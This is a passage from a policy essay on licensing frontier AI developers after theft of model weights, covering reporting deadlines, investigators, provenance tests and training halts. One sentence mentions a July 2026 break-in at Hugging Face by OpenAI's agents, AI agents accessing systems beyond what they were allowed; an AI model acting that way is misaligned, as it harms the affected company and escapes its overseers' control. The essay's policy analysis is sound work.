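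### Three objections

A company that ignored its security plan for a year could file an honest report and hope to escape the consequences. An early FAA reporting form denied protection for reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Moran's bill has no such exclusion, but adding one would give the most careless companies the most to lose by being candid. A licence could instead apply the use restriction to every truthful report but deny any waiver of penalties to a licensee that had knowingly dropped a required control. Regular audits would make this threat credible, because they produce evidence that doesn't depend on the report.

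Critics can also object that theft by an adversary is not an honest mistake. Unlike a pilot's misreading of an altimeter, it involves a spy who wants the next break-in to succeed and will study whatever investigators publish. But the protection concerns the developer's conduct, and a developer who forgot about a backup still made a mistake, even if a spy found it.

Under aviation law, the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a deliberate crime may have caused a crash. Under the same rule, the FBI would lead almost every investigation of stolen weights, so a licence would need to provide for two inquiries at once. The police would look for the thief and the stolen copy while a separate investigator examined why the defences failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board ran a similar inquiry with full cooperation from law enforcement and intelligence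 agencies. Its successor could leave technical details out of its published reports, as a public notice of the theft would.

The most awkward objection is that intruders would target the investigator's files as well as the government's incident reports. Both federal bills would send those reports to the Commerce Department, and hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023. Moran's bill would also require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report involving an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

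Investigators can reduce this danger by examining the evidence at the developer's premises, never copying the weights, and keeping their notes on machines with no outside connection. Members of Congress need to know that a theft has happened but not which software flaw the thief used. Some risk would remain, but without an investigation the same flaw could go unfixed at every other developer.

### Choosing an investigator

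| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | Can compel evidence and draw on intelligence | Needs scarce staff, and politicians can weaken it |
| Firm hired by the licensee | Can start within hours | The licensee chooses it, pays it and may keep its findings secret |
| Accredited third party | The licensing body checks its skill and independence in advance | Needs legal authority to demand evidence |

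The immediate difficulty for a government body is staffing. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency has since added more than 200 and expects over 400 more, but in September 2026 about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance. A government investigator may also have to examine mistakes by other officials, such as an agency ignoring a warning.

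A firm hired by the developer will usually arrive first, and the developer needs its help to expel the intruder. Companies often hire such firms through their lawyers, hoping to keep the findings privileged, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. The risk of disclosure gives companies a reason to ask for less in writing. The firm's repairs can also destroy evidence. During the Microsoft case, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to weigh shutting down the compromised systems against keeping them running for analysis.

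Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident. The auditor that approved a licensee's security should not investigate its failure, because it might be investigating its own mistake. The investigator also should not be hired or paid by the developer under investigation. The licensing body could instead choose one from an accredited list and pay for it through a levy on all licensees.

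These investigators could divide the work. The hired firm would expel the intruder but would have to copy the affected disks before wiping them. An accredited investigator would take charge of the copies and establish the facts. A small government board would issue subpoenas and decide the cause. With only a few licensees, the board might go years without a case, so it could borrow specialists as needed.

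## When a suspicion must be reported and what an investigation can establish

An outside investigation cannot start until the developer tells someone that its weights may have been stolen. Existing rules and bills differ on how much the developer must know before it has to report and how quickly it must then do so.

| Rule | Trigger | Time | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules | An attack on the site is under way or imminent | 15 minutes | NRC |
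| US nuclear rules | Reason to believe that someone stole material, or tried or threatened to | 1 hour | NRC |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National cybersecurity authority |
| GDPR (EU) | Awareness of a personal data breach that may put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | National data protection regulator |
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
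| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reasonable belief that someone gained unauthorised access to weights | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief that a theft led to death or injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Reasonable belief that a theft led to death or injury | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
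| SEC rule | Determination that an attack is material | 4 business days | Investors |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Awareness of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowledge or reasonable belief of a theft, or of an attempt with a credible prospect | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| SB 53, California | Discovery of a theft that led to death or injury | 15 days | Cal OES |

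The most common deadline is 72 hours, but the due date also depends on which event starts the 72 hours. If that event is forming a "reasonable belief", a developer that needs three weeks of log analysis to form one can report on day 24 and still be on time.

### What a fast report can achieve

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief can copy it in just under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, or in about 12 days at one megabyte a second.

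Only the two nuclear deadlines would expire before the faster copy was complete, and only if the developer noticed the transfer almost at once. The slower copy leaves more time, but a developer that notices it can cut the connection without waiting for officials. So a report usually limits later harm rather than stopping the copying. A delay of a few hours will often make little difference to searching for the copy or warning other developers, but a delay of several weeks could make most of that work pointless.

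### Four possible triggers

The earliest possible trigger is an attempt to reach the weights, whether or not it succeeds. A credible suspicion requires specific evidence of a compromise that the developer cannot otherwise explain after a quick check. A reasonable belief requires enough evidence for a careful person to conclude that a compromise happened. Confirmation requires proof that a usable copy reached someone unauthorised.

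In an invented example, an intruder uses a contractor's account to copy a model on the night of 20 February. On 1 March the developer's system blocks another login to the weights server from that account. On 3 March an engineer discovers that the account was active on 20 February and that six hours of that night's access log are missing. On 10 March investigators find from network records that 1.1 terabytes left the server on the night of the theft for an address nobody recognises. On 2 June police seize a computer that holds the decrypted file. With a 72-hour deadline, the reports would be due as follows.

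| Trigger | Date met | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1 March | 4 March |
| Credible suspicion | 3 March | 6 March |
| Reasonable belief | 10 March | 13 March |
| Confirmation | 2 June | 5 June |

The copying was over before any of these dates. The first three triggers differ by nine days at most, but if the developer had to report only after confirming the theft, officials would not learn of it for 15 weeks. Reporting would also depend on a lucky seizure, because the developer might never get proof if the thief kept the file hidden.

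In a second invented case, an alarm sounds on a Friday night when 900 gigabytes leave another developer's weights storage for an unknown address. The engineer on duty cannot explain the transfer. On Monday a colleague returns from leave and identifies the address as a new backup site, and the site's records show that nobody else has opened the file. If the developer had to report credible suspicions, it would have filed a report on Saturday and retracted it on Monday, and two officials would have spent part of the weekend on it. Under the three higher triggers it would have filed nothing, because nobody had attacked it and the evidence never went beyond an unexplained transfer.

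A claim to have stolen a model's weights should not be enough on its own to require a report. In June 2026 someone offered what they claimed was a large set of data from Notion, a maker of workplace software. *Security update (July ‘26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that the company investigated with outside help and found the material fabricated. A licence could require a report only when the person making the claim provides a sample that matches the real weights or when other evidence supports the claim.

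A licence also has to specify whose suspicion starts the reporting deadline. On 2 March 2025, the security company GitGuardian warned an employee of the AI company xAI that a private access key was visible in the employee's public code. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). It still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The key let its holder query the models, which is far less serious than taking their weights. But if a 72-hour deadline had started with the warning to the employee, xAI would have been 56 days late by the time its security team was contacted. If the deadline had started with that contact, xAI would have had until 3 May.

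A sensible rule would start the deadline when a warning reaches anyone who handles weights or security, and require everyone else to forward warnings the same day. This is a compromise between counting only the security team's knowledge, which would reward companies whose employees don't pass on warnings, and counting every employee's knowledge, which would be harsh if an automated email went to someone who had nothing to do with the model.

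Employees and executives may also disagree about what the evidence means. After the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, several employees feared that China or another power had tried to steal the company's technology, while executives saw no foreign ties, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). If the duty to report depends on the company's overall view, executives can overrule the people closest to the evidence.

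A licence can reduce that discretion by listing facts that count as a credible suspicion unless the developer explains them within a day. The list might include a large unexplained transfer from the weights network, a decryption key used outside approved software, a gap in a critical log, and a specific warning from a government agency. Attempts to enter the weights network would also belong on the list, even if they failed, because the same intruder may have got in earlier.

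### How many alarms are real

Suppose a licensee has 40 false alarms a year and one real theft every ten years. Only about one alarm in 400 would be real. If five such licensees reported every alarm, the licensing body would receive about four reports a week, but only one about a real theft every two years. Its staff would probably stop expecting any report to matter.

A quick check before reporting changes the share of reports that are false. The next table assumes that a one-day check explains 95% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses one real theft in ten. It also assumes that a full investigation leaves only one false report per decade, but that in half of real thefts the evidence needed for a reasonable belief is missing.

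| The licensee reports | False reports in ten years | Real thefts reported | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 400 | All | 1 in 401 |
| Alarms still unexplained after a day | 20 | 90% | about 1 in 23 |
| Alarms that lead to a reasonable belief | 1 | 50% | 1 in 3 |

The numbers are invented, but real ones would involve the same trade-off. With five licensees, the one-day check would produce about ten false reports a year, which a small office could handle. The stricter trigger would save the office nearly all of that work, but half the thefts would go unreported. A false report is also much less of a burden if the licensee can withdraw it by telephone, as nuclear licensees can.

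Because the developer itself would decide which alarms it had explained, it should record every alarm it dismissed and why, much as the GDPR requires records of unreported breaches. An auditor could then check a sample of these records.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In its first bulletin, the company said that someone had used internal credentials to read settings in which a limited number of customers stored passwords and keys, but that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts. This was still its published position on 7 November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

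Two days later Fireworks disclosed that the hackers had also stolen customers' account and billing information, and that there had been a second breach through a cloud provider, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The update also covered datasets and incomplete AI models, according to Gil in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*.

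Fireworks' customers were revising their own accounts of the incident at the same time. The timeline below combines notices from Fireworks, Notion, the ride-hailing company Uber and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Notion's dates come from UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Cursor's later findings come from Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026).

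| Date in 2026 | What happened or what a company reported |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber that hackers used stolen credentials to enter Uber's account |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the hackers reached its data, including drivers' personal information |
| 24 October | Hackers get into Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider |
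| 30 October | Cursor announces that its marketplace had carried a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about unauthorised access, which Notion at first believes affected only synthetic test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the hackers may have reached real customer data |
| 8 November | Notion has a confirmed list of the exposed data, which includes users' chats with its AI |
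| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its update on both breaches |
| 13 November | Cursor traces its breach to a key that it had given to Fireworks |

Cursor's first notice said up to 5,000 users might be affected, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The notice did not connect the attack to Fireworks. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, seems to have been the first to make that connection publicly. He described his account on a podcast as preliminary, and Infobae noted at the time that neither company had confirmed it. An early suspicion can be right before anyone can prove it, which is a reason to let officials hear it in confidence.

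Reports still conflict on what AI material the hackers took and in which breach. Greig links the datasets and other AI data to the second breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, links the partly built models to the first. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the compromised data. None of these accounts establishes whether the hackers took a complete model that they could run. The models were probably customers' adapted versions of open ones, so their loss would be far less dangerous than the theft of a frontier model.

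If a licence had required only one report, due 72 hours after discovery, Fireworks would have filed it on 9 October. Judging by its bulletin, Fireworks would have said that it had found no evidence of access to models. That statement could have been true and still misled officials for a month. A first report should therefore separate what the company has checked and ruled out from what it has not yet checked, and the company should have to correct the report as soon as an important fact changes.

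The case also shows that suppliers can delay a report. Notion first heard from Fireworks 27 days after the first breach was discovered and nine days after the second. A licensee that lets another company store or run its weights should have to include a contract term requiring that company to warn it immediately of a break-in. Otherwise the licensee's own reporting deadline might not start until weeks after the supplier noticed the break-in.

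### What investigators examine

Investigators first make exact copies of the affected disks, and of memory where possible, before anyone repairs or restarts the machines. They calculate a digital fingerprint of each copy so that they can later show that nobody changed it. The developer may need to restore the service within hours, and the copies let it do so without destroying the evidence. A licence should make preserving evidence in this way a standing duty, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve records.

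Access records show which accounts and programs opened the weights, when, and from which machines. Investigators compare these records with the register of authorised copies and with what employees were doing at the time. If an engineer's account opened the file, the engineer may have done it, or someone may have taken over the account. Door records, device data and interviews can help establish which happened.

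Records of outbound traffic show how much data left the network and where it went. Encryption often hides the contents, so investigators may have to infer a theft from the size and timing of a transfer. A transfer of 1.02 terabytes on the night someone opened a one-terabyte file is strong evidence of theft, but the same amount spread over several months of ordinary traffic is much harder to detect.

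Records of decryption keys matter most when the thief took an encrypted file. Investigators need to know each time a system released the key, and to which program. They also look for small events that came before large ones. The security company Wiz traced two access keys for paid AI services that criminals stole in the autumn 2026 attacks on AI platforms. According to Infobae, someone tested each key with a single query within about 30 minutes of the break-in, and heavy use began four days later for one key and seven for the other. One key was then used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. A company that kept only daily totals might have noticed the surge but missed the test query, which showed roughly when the theft happened.

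All of this depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Ninety days of logs would easily cover an intrusion of that length. But in September 2025 Google described a campaign in which suspected Chinese spies went unnoticed for 393 days on average, often longer than the victims had kept their logs.

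Ninety days is also how long Amazon's cloud service keeps its default history of account activity. Investigators who relied on that history would see less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion and would not see how it began. Spies are likely to target frontier weights, so a licence should base log retention on long intrusions rather than the median. The two-year minimum that the Cyber Safety Review Board advised for signing keys would cover a 393-day intrusion. The developer should store the logs where an intruder who controls the weights server cannot alter them.

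### Why a clean search rarely clears a licensee

A developer that has found no evidence of copying will want the licensing body to close the case. The more likely the search was to detect a theft, the stronger the evidence that none occurred.

Suppose investigators start with a 20% chance that someone copied the weights, and copying would show up in the surviving logs 60% of the time. In 1,000 similar cases, 200 would involve copying, and 80 of those would leave no trace in the logs. The 800 cases without copying would leave no trace either. If investigators find nothing, the chance that someone copied the weights is therefore 80 in 880, or about 9%. If copying would show up in the logs 99% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.25%. The developer would report the same result in both cases, but only the second search comes close to ruling out copying.

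Missing logs can leave a question permanently unanswered, as they did in the inquiry into Microsoft's stolen signing key. Some companies respond to such uncertainty by assuming a compromise. Northflank, another platform attacked in October 2026, told customers to treat all their stored settings as compromised and replace their credentials while its investigation continued, according to Infobae. A developer has no comparable remedy for the weights of a finished model, which can't be replaced in minutes like a password.

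A developer can sometimes prove that copying was impossible. If an intruder had access for three days and the only outgoing link carried at most one megabyte a second, no more than about 259 gigabytes could have left, roughly a quarter of a one-terabyte model. Investigators would still have to allow for compression and confirm that nobody bypassed the limit. Encryption offers similar reassurance if the key never left a protected device. Both defences must be in place before the attack, so a developer that wants to be able to rule out copying has a reason to install them in advance.

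If investigators can neither confirm nor rule out a theft, the case should remain a suspected compromise. This avoids unfairly punishing the developer as if the theft were certain, or recklessly telling other developers and governments that the model is safe.

### Testing a suspect model

Sometimes the best evidence turns up outside the developer's network, when someone publishes, sells or rents out a model that looks like the stolen one. Investigators can then run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model came from another's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes the most rigorous version, which requires the weights of both models.

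The test relies on hidden units, the intermediate values that each layer of a model calculates. Reordering them within a layer does not change what the model does, provided that the connected weights move with them. Neither the random numbers that training starts from nor ordinary training methods favour any order, so training was just as likely to produce a shuffled version of the developer's model as the original.

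If someone trained the suspect model independently, it should not resemble the original any more than it resembles the shuffled versions. A model that the thief adapted from the stolen weights would normally keep the original order, and so would match the original much better. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the developer's model is to the suspect.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the developer's model at random and measure the similarity again.
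3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how many shuffled versions match the suspect at least as well as the original does, breaking ties at random.

The p-value is the probability that an independent model would look at least this similar by chance. With T shuffled versions, of which k match at least as well as the original:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles to compare Meta's Llama 2 with other models. No shuffled version matched a model adapted from Llama 2 as well as the original did, so the p-value was 1/100, or 0.01. For an unrelated model the p-value was 0.63, which means 62 shuffled versions matched it at least as well as the original did.

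With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and running millions to lower that limit would be slow. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. A known formula turns the result into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

The team tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. The team also confirmed that the Mistral model leaked in January 2024 was derived from Llama 2.

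A low p-value is reliable even if investigators know nothing about how the suspect model was trained, because the calculation depends only on how the developer trained its own model. Investigators also know the rate of false matches in advance. With a cut-off of 0.01, investigators who compared the stolen model with 500 unrelated ones should expect five false matches. A much stricter cut-off would nearly eliminate them, and the related pairs in the study would easily have passed it.

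The exact test offers no such guarantee against missed thefts, because a thief who reorders the hidden units after adapting the model defeats it without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test, which also works on models with different architectures. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, each time using a different set of internal signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree. A thief would probably have to reorder both sets of signals in the same way. The test separated all 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated pairs. It also worked in each of 32 experiments in which the team replaced and retrained the main processing block of a different layer.

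The robust test gives no exact p-values, though in practice its results behaved much like them. When the team compared two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, one of the test's four results was 0.027. An investigator using the common cut-off of 0.05 would have wrongly declared a match. With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 nearly a fifth of the time, so the false match is a reason to use a stricter cut-off, not to doubt the method. The team described its simulated thief as only "somewhat strong", and a government with time and computing power might do better. The experiments also used models of up to 70 billion weights, far smaller than the trillion-weight model in the example above.

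A thief who rents out access to the model will not hand over its weights, so investigators would need a black-box test, which uses only the model's answers. Simply comparing outputs works badly. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of one adapted version of Llama 2 differed more from the original's than those of two unrelated models did.

In 2025, Rohith Kuditipudi, one of Zhu's co-authors, and colleagues proposed a better method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. If a suspect model's recall follows the random order of the original model's training data, the two models are very likely related. In tests on more than 40 adapted models, the method gave p-values of around one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The developer must have kept a record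 of the training order, which a licence could easily require, and the investigator must be able to estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to each text. A thief could obstruct that estimate by limiting what the service reveals.

Developers can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on a suspect service. However, further training may remove this behaviour, and a filter may hide it.

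Even a perfect match would not prove theft, because an authorised customer might have adapted the model, or both models might descend from the same open one. The test does help distinguish theft from distillation, because a model trained from fresh random weights on another model's answers counts as independent. Investigators would have to read the result alongside the access records. None of these methods can help when a foreign government runs the stolen model in secret, which may be the most important case.

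### A staged duty to report

The licensing body needs a warning before the developer can explain what happened, and the explanation may come much later, so a single deadline cannot cover both. The nuclear rules, the NIS2 Directive and the European code all split the report into stages, and a licence could combine their features.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | One hour after a credible suspicion if copying may be continuing, otherwise 24 hours | Which model, whether the intruder may still be inside, and a contact who is always available |
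| Known facts | 72 hours after the credible suspicion | Exposed copies, encryption and keys, the period that the logs cover, and what the developer has not yet checked |
| Updates | As soon as an important fact changes, and at least every four weeks | Corrections and new findings |
| Final report | 60 days after the investigation ends, and no later than a year after the notice | Cause, repairs, and whether the developer has confirmed a theft, ruled one out or been unable to decide |

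The one-year limit would stop a developer from avoiding a final report by keeping its investigation open indefinitely. If the answer was still unknown by then, the developer would have to explain which evidence was missing and why.

AI companies already disclose incidents in a similar way. Hugging Face published its first notice within days of detecting the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It named what the intruder had reached and acknowledged that it was still assessing whether customer or partner data was affected (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, an update on 29 July and its findings on 26 August. Both companies chose what to publish and when, but a licence would limit that choice.

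One objection to the 72-hour deadline is that a licensee might not be able to get outside help in time, even if it had done nothing wrong. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reported that in October 2026 a surge of AI-assisted attacks was starting to overwhelm the firms that companies hire to respond to break-ins. This is a good reason to limit the 72-hour report to facts that the licensee's own staff can establish, and to accept "not yet known" as an answer. It is a weaker reason to delay the report, because other developers most need the warning during a surge of attacks. A licence could also require developers to keep a response firm under contract.

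Companies also worry about putting early mistakes in writing. In its notice about a 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, OpenAI described the affected users too narrowly. It corrected the notice 23 days later (OpenAI, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). A licence should penalise statements that the developer knew to be false or didn't try to check, but not honest errors that it corrects promptly.

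Some engineers will fairly object that long forms take them away from fighting the attack. But an immediate notice with three facts takes only a few minutes by telephone, and someone else can make the call.

The hardest objection to the staged duty is that a careful developer with a small gap in its logs could remain under suspicion for years in a case nobody can resolve. Customers or insurers might treat it as if it had lost the model. The duty makes this more likely because it requires the developer to admit uncertainty. The licensing body can limit the harm by keeping unresolved findings confidential and closing the case once freely available models are equally capable. Without new evidence, it could not honestly clear the developer before then.

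## Whether further training should stop after a theft

An investigation into stolen weights can last for months, and the developer will want to keep training its next model in the meantime. Halting training might protect that model, though it cannot bring back the stolen copy. The licensing body has to decide whether the protection is worth the delay.

### The case for a halt

An intruder who has copied one model may still be inside the network or know a way back in. Hackers got into Fireworks AI a second time 18 days after the company discovered the first breach.

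Further training gives an intruder with lasting access more to steal. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, so they can resume after a hardware failure. Later checkpoints are usually more capable, so the intruder could keep collecting them and stay level with the developer at almost no cost.

A halt also makes repairs easier. Engineers may have to replace every password and key, reinstall servers from clean copies and check the software that runs the training. This is hard to do while thousands of chips depend on the same systems.

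The other argument concerns the training licence, which the licensing body granted because it had approved the developer's security plan. If the developer dropped a control that the plan required, it no longer meets the condition of the licence. If it followed the plan and lost the weights anyway, the position is less clear, because one theft doesn't prove that the plan was bad. But the licensing body now knows that a capable attacker wants this developer's weights and has stolen them once, which it did not know when it approved the plan.

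### The case against

If the intruder has gone and the developer has closed the way in, halting training protects very little. Rivals would keep working during the halt, and the thief, who may be one of them, could train the stolen model further. After a theft, the developer's remaining lead over the thief depends mostly on what it builds next, so a halt would do the developer the most harm at that point.

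A halt can also delay defensive work, because a developer trying to find software flaws before the thief does might find more of them with its next model. Orders that stop people using existing models could do more immediate harm. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial frontier models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Nobody had ordered the providers to withdraw their models, but the case shows that restrictions on a model can obstruct the people responding to an attack.

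Halting training after a theft could discourage developers from reporting it, which worries me more than the lost time. Suppose a report always leads to a two-month halt, and a developer thinks officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the theft by other means. Reporting would be the better choice for the developer only if the penalty for being caught hiding the theft were worse than a 20-month delay. A licence can reduce this problem by keeping halts short for developers that report promptly and making them much longer for those that hide a theft.

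### A break-even rule

A simple rule compares the loss that a halt prevents with the time it takes. The developer should halt if:

(r0 − r1) × V > d

Here r0 is the chance of a second theft if training continues, and r1 is the chance if the developer first stops and rebuilds its security. V is the lead that a second theft would destroy, and d is the length of the halt, both in months.

Suppose the chance of a second theft is 0.5 without a rebuild and 0.1 with one, the lead is six months, and the halt would last two months. The halt would save an expected (0.5 − 0.1) × 6 = 2.4 months of lead and use up two, so it is barely worthwhile. The next table varies one number at a time.

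| Case | Expected saving in months | Halt in months | Worth halting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.4 | 2 | Yes |
| The intruder has probably left (r0 = 0.3) | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| The rebuild is only partly effective (r1 = 0.3) | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| The lead is three months | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| The lead is twelve months | 4.8 | 2 | Yes |
| The rebuild takes three months | 2.4 | 3 | No |
| The rebuild takes two weeks | 2.4 | 0.5 | Yes |

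No developer will know these numbers precisely, and modest errors can reverse the answer, so the rule is more useful for showing how long a halt could reasonably last. With the original numbers, the limit is 2.4 months, or about ten weeks. It falls to about five weeks if the developer is only half sure that anyone broke in and the rebuild would achieve nothing without a break-in. A two-week halt is much easier to justify, because with a six-month lead it need only reduce the chance of a second theft by a little over eight percentage points.

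The rule treats a month lost to a halt as equal to a month lost to a thief. But the developer loses ground to every rival during a halt, whereas a theft helps only the thief and anyone who gets a copy from the thief. The rule is therefore somewhat too favourable to halting.

More seriously, it also leaves out the harm a second stolen model could do to the public. If the licensing body judged that harm to be as bad as losing another six months of lead, V would be 12 and the expected saving 4.8 months. The main justification for a compulsory halt is that the developer's stake differs from the public's, so the developer's own interests may not favour stopping.

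### How long a stolen model stays exceptional

V depends partly on how soon anyone could download an equally good model for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. The widely cited 2026 estimate is about four months.

Suppose a thief takes a model on the day its training ends, and the developer releases it two months later. If open models then take four months to catch up, the thief's model stays ahead of them for six months, the value of V used above. With a lag of three months, V would be five and the expected saving would be exactly two months, so the rule would not settle whether to halt. If the developer had already released the model before the theft, V would be no more than four, and the expected saving would be less than the two months lost to the halt.

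These estimates describe general ability. Open models could take longer to match a particular skill, such as designing pathogens, and their developers might choose not to release a model with that skill. So I think four months is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary frontier model, but probably too short for one that has such a skill or can automate much of AI research.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

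The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties cover any theft of frontier weights, but the power to stop work is in a separate section. Section 8 of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, but only after finding that one of these activities presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

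The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of the bill's descriptions, such as a model giving help with a biological weapon when that help is not publicly available. "Imminent" means present or impending.

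The Secretary could act quickly through a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. Within the first ten days, the developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.

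A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and issued a final order on the last possible day, 15 April, the developer could be restricted until 14 July without a renewal. That is about four and a half months, nearly twice the 2.4-month limit in the worked example.

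To help shorten the restriction, each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. The developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. An order could also cover only part of the work or depend on particular security measures. For instance, the Secretary could forbid training only at sites that didn't limit outgoing data.

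A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order could lead to large daily fines and, if the violation was deliberate, up to ten years in prison.

A theft alone would not justify an order. The Secretary would have to trace the imminent danger to the developer's own activity, and the danger from a stolen copy comes from what the thief does with it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, which would cover poorly protected weights, but storage is not on the list of activities that can justify an order.

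The Secretary's best argument would be that further training on a breached network was about to give a dangerous model to a hostile group. The argument might succeed if investigators knew that the intruder was still inside and the next model was nearly finished. It would be much weaker if the theft was six months old and nobody knew whether the intruder had left.

The very largest developers would also have independent verifiers, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A verifier might notice training continuing on a compromised network, but the Secretary would still need to make the same finding.

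An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. By default, it would also apply to modified versions of the model, which might include a version adapted by a thief. But the thief would have no duty to obey the order, because a thief is not one of the parties it binds.

One clause makes section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later law on training licences that allowed suspension on that ground would have to mention section 8 expressly. Suspending a developer for breaking its security plan would probably rest on a different ground, though a developer with good lawyers would dispute that.

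The clause would also limit an existing power. The Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models about a month before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Those controls restricted who could use the models, and there is no sign that they stopped Anthropic from training others. American export controls have one advantage after a theft, because they can apply to someone who passes on a controlled item abroad, but they would be harder to enforce against a foreign intelligence service.

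### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The bill generally covers systems whose development used computing power costing more than $100 million, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

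When writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring a range of responses matched to the danger. It could require slowing a model down or disabling one capability before suspending or closing the whole system. It could also require organisations that depend on the model to switch to a backup or an earlier version. These milder steps would matter if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

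Once the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system ran) and warn its users. The department would then check that the company had complied. After a theft, investigators could use the preserved weights in a provenance test.

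A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order's issue, the company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. In that respect it protects the company less than the FRONTIER Act does.

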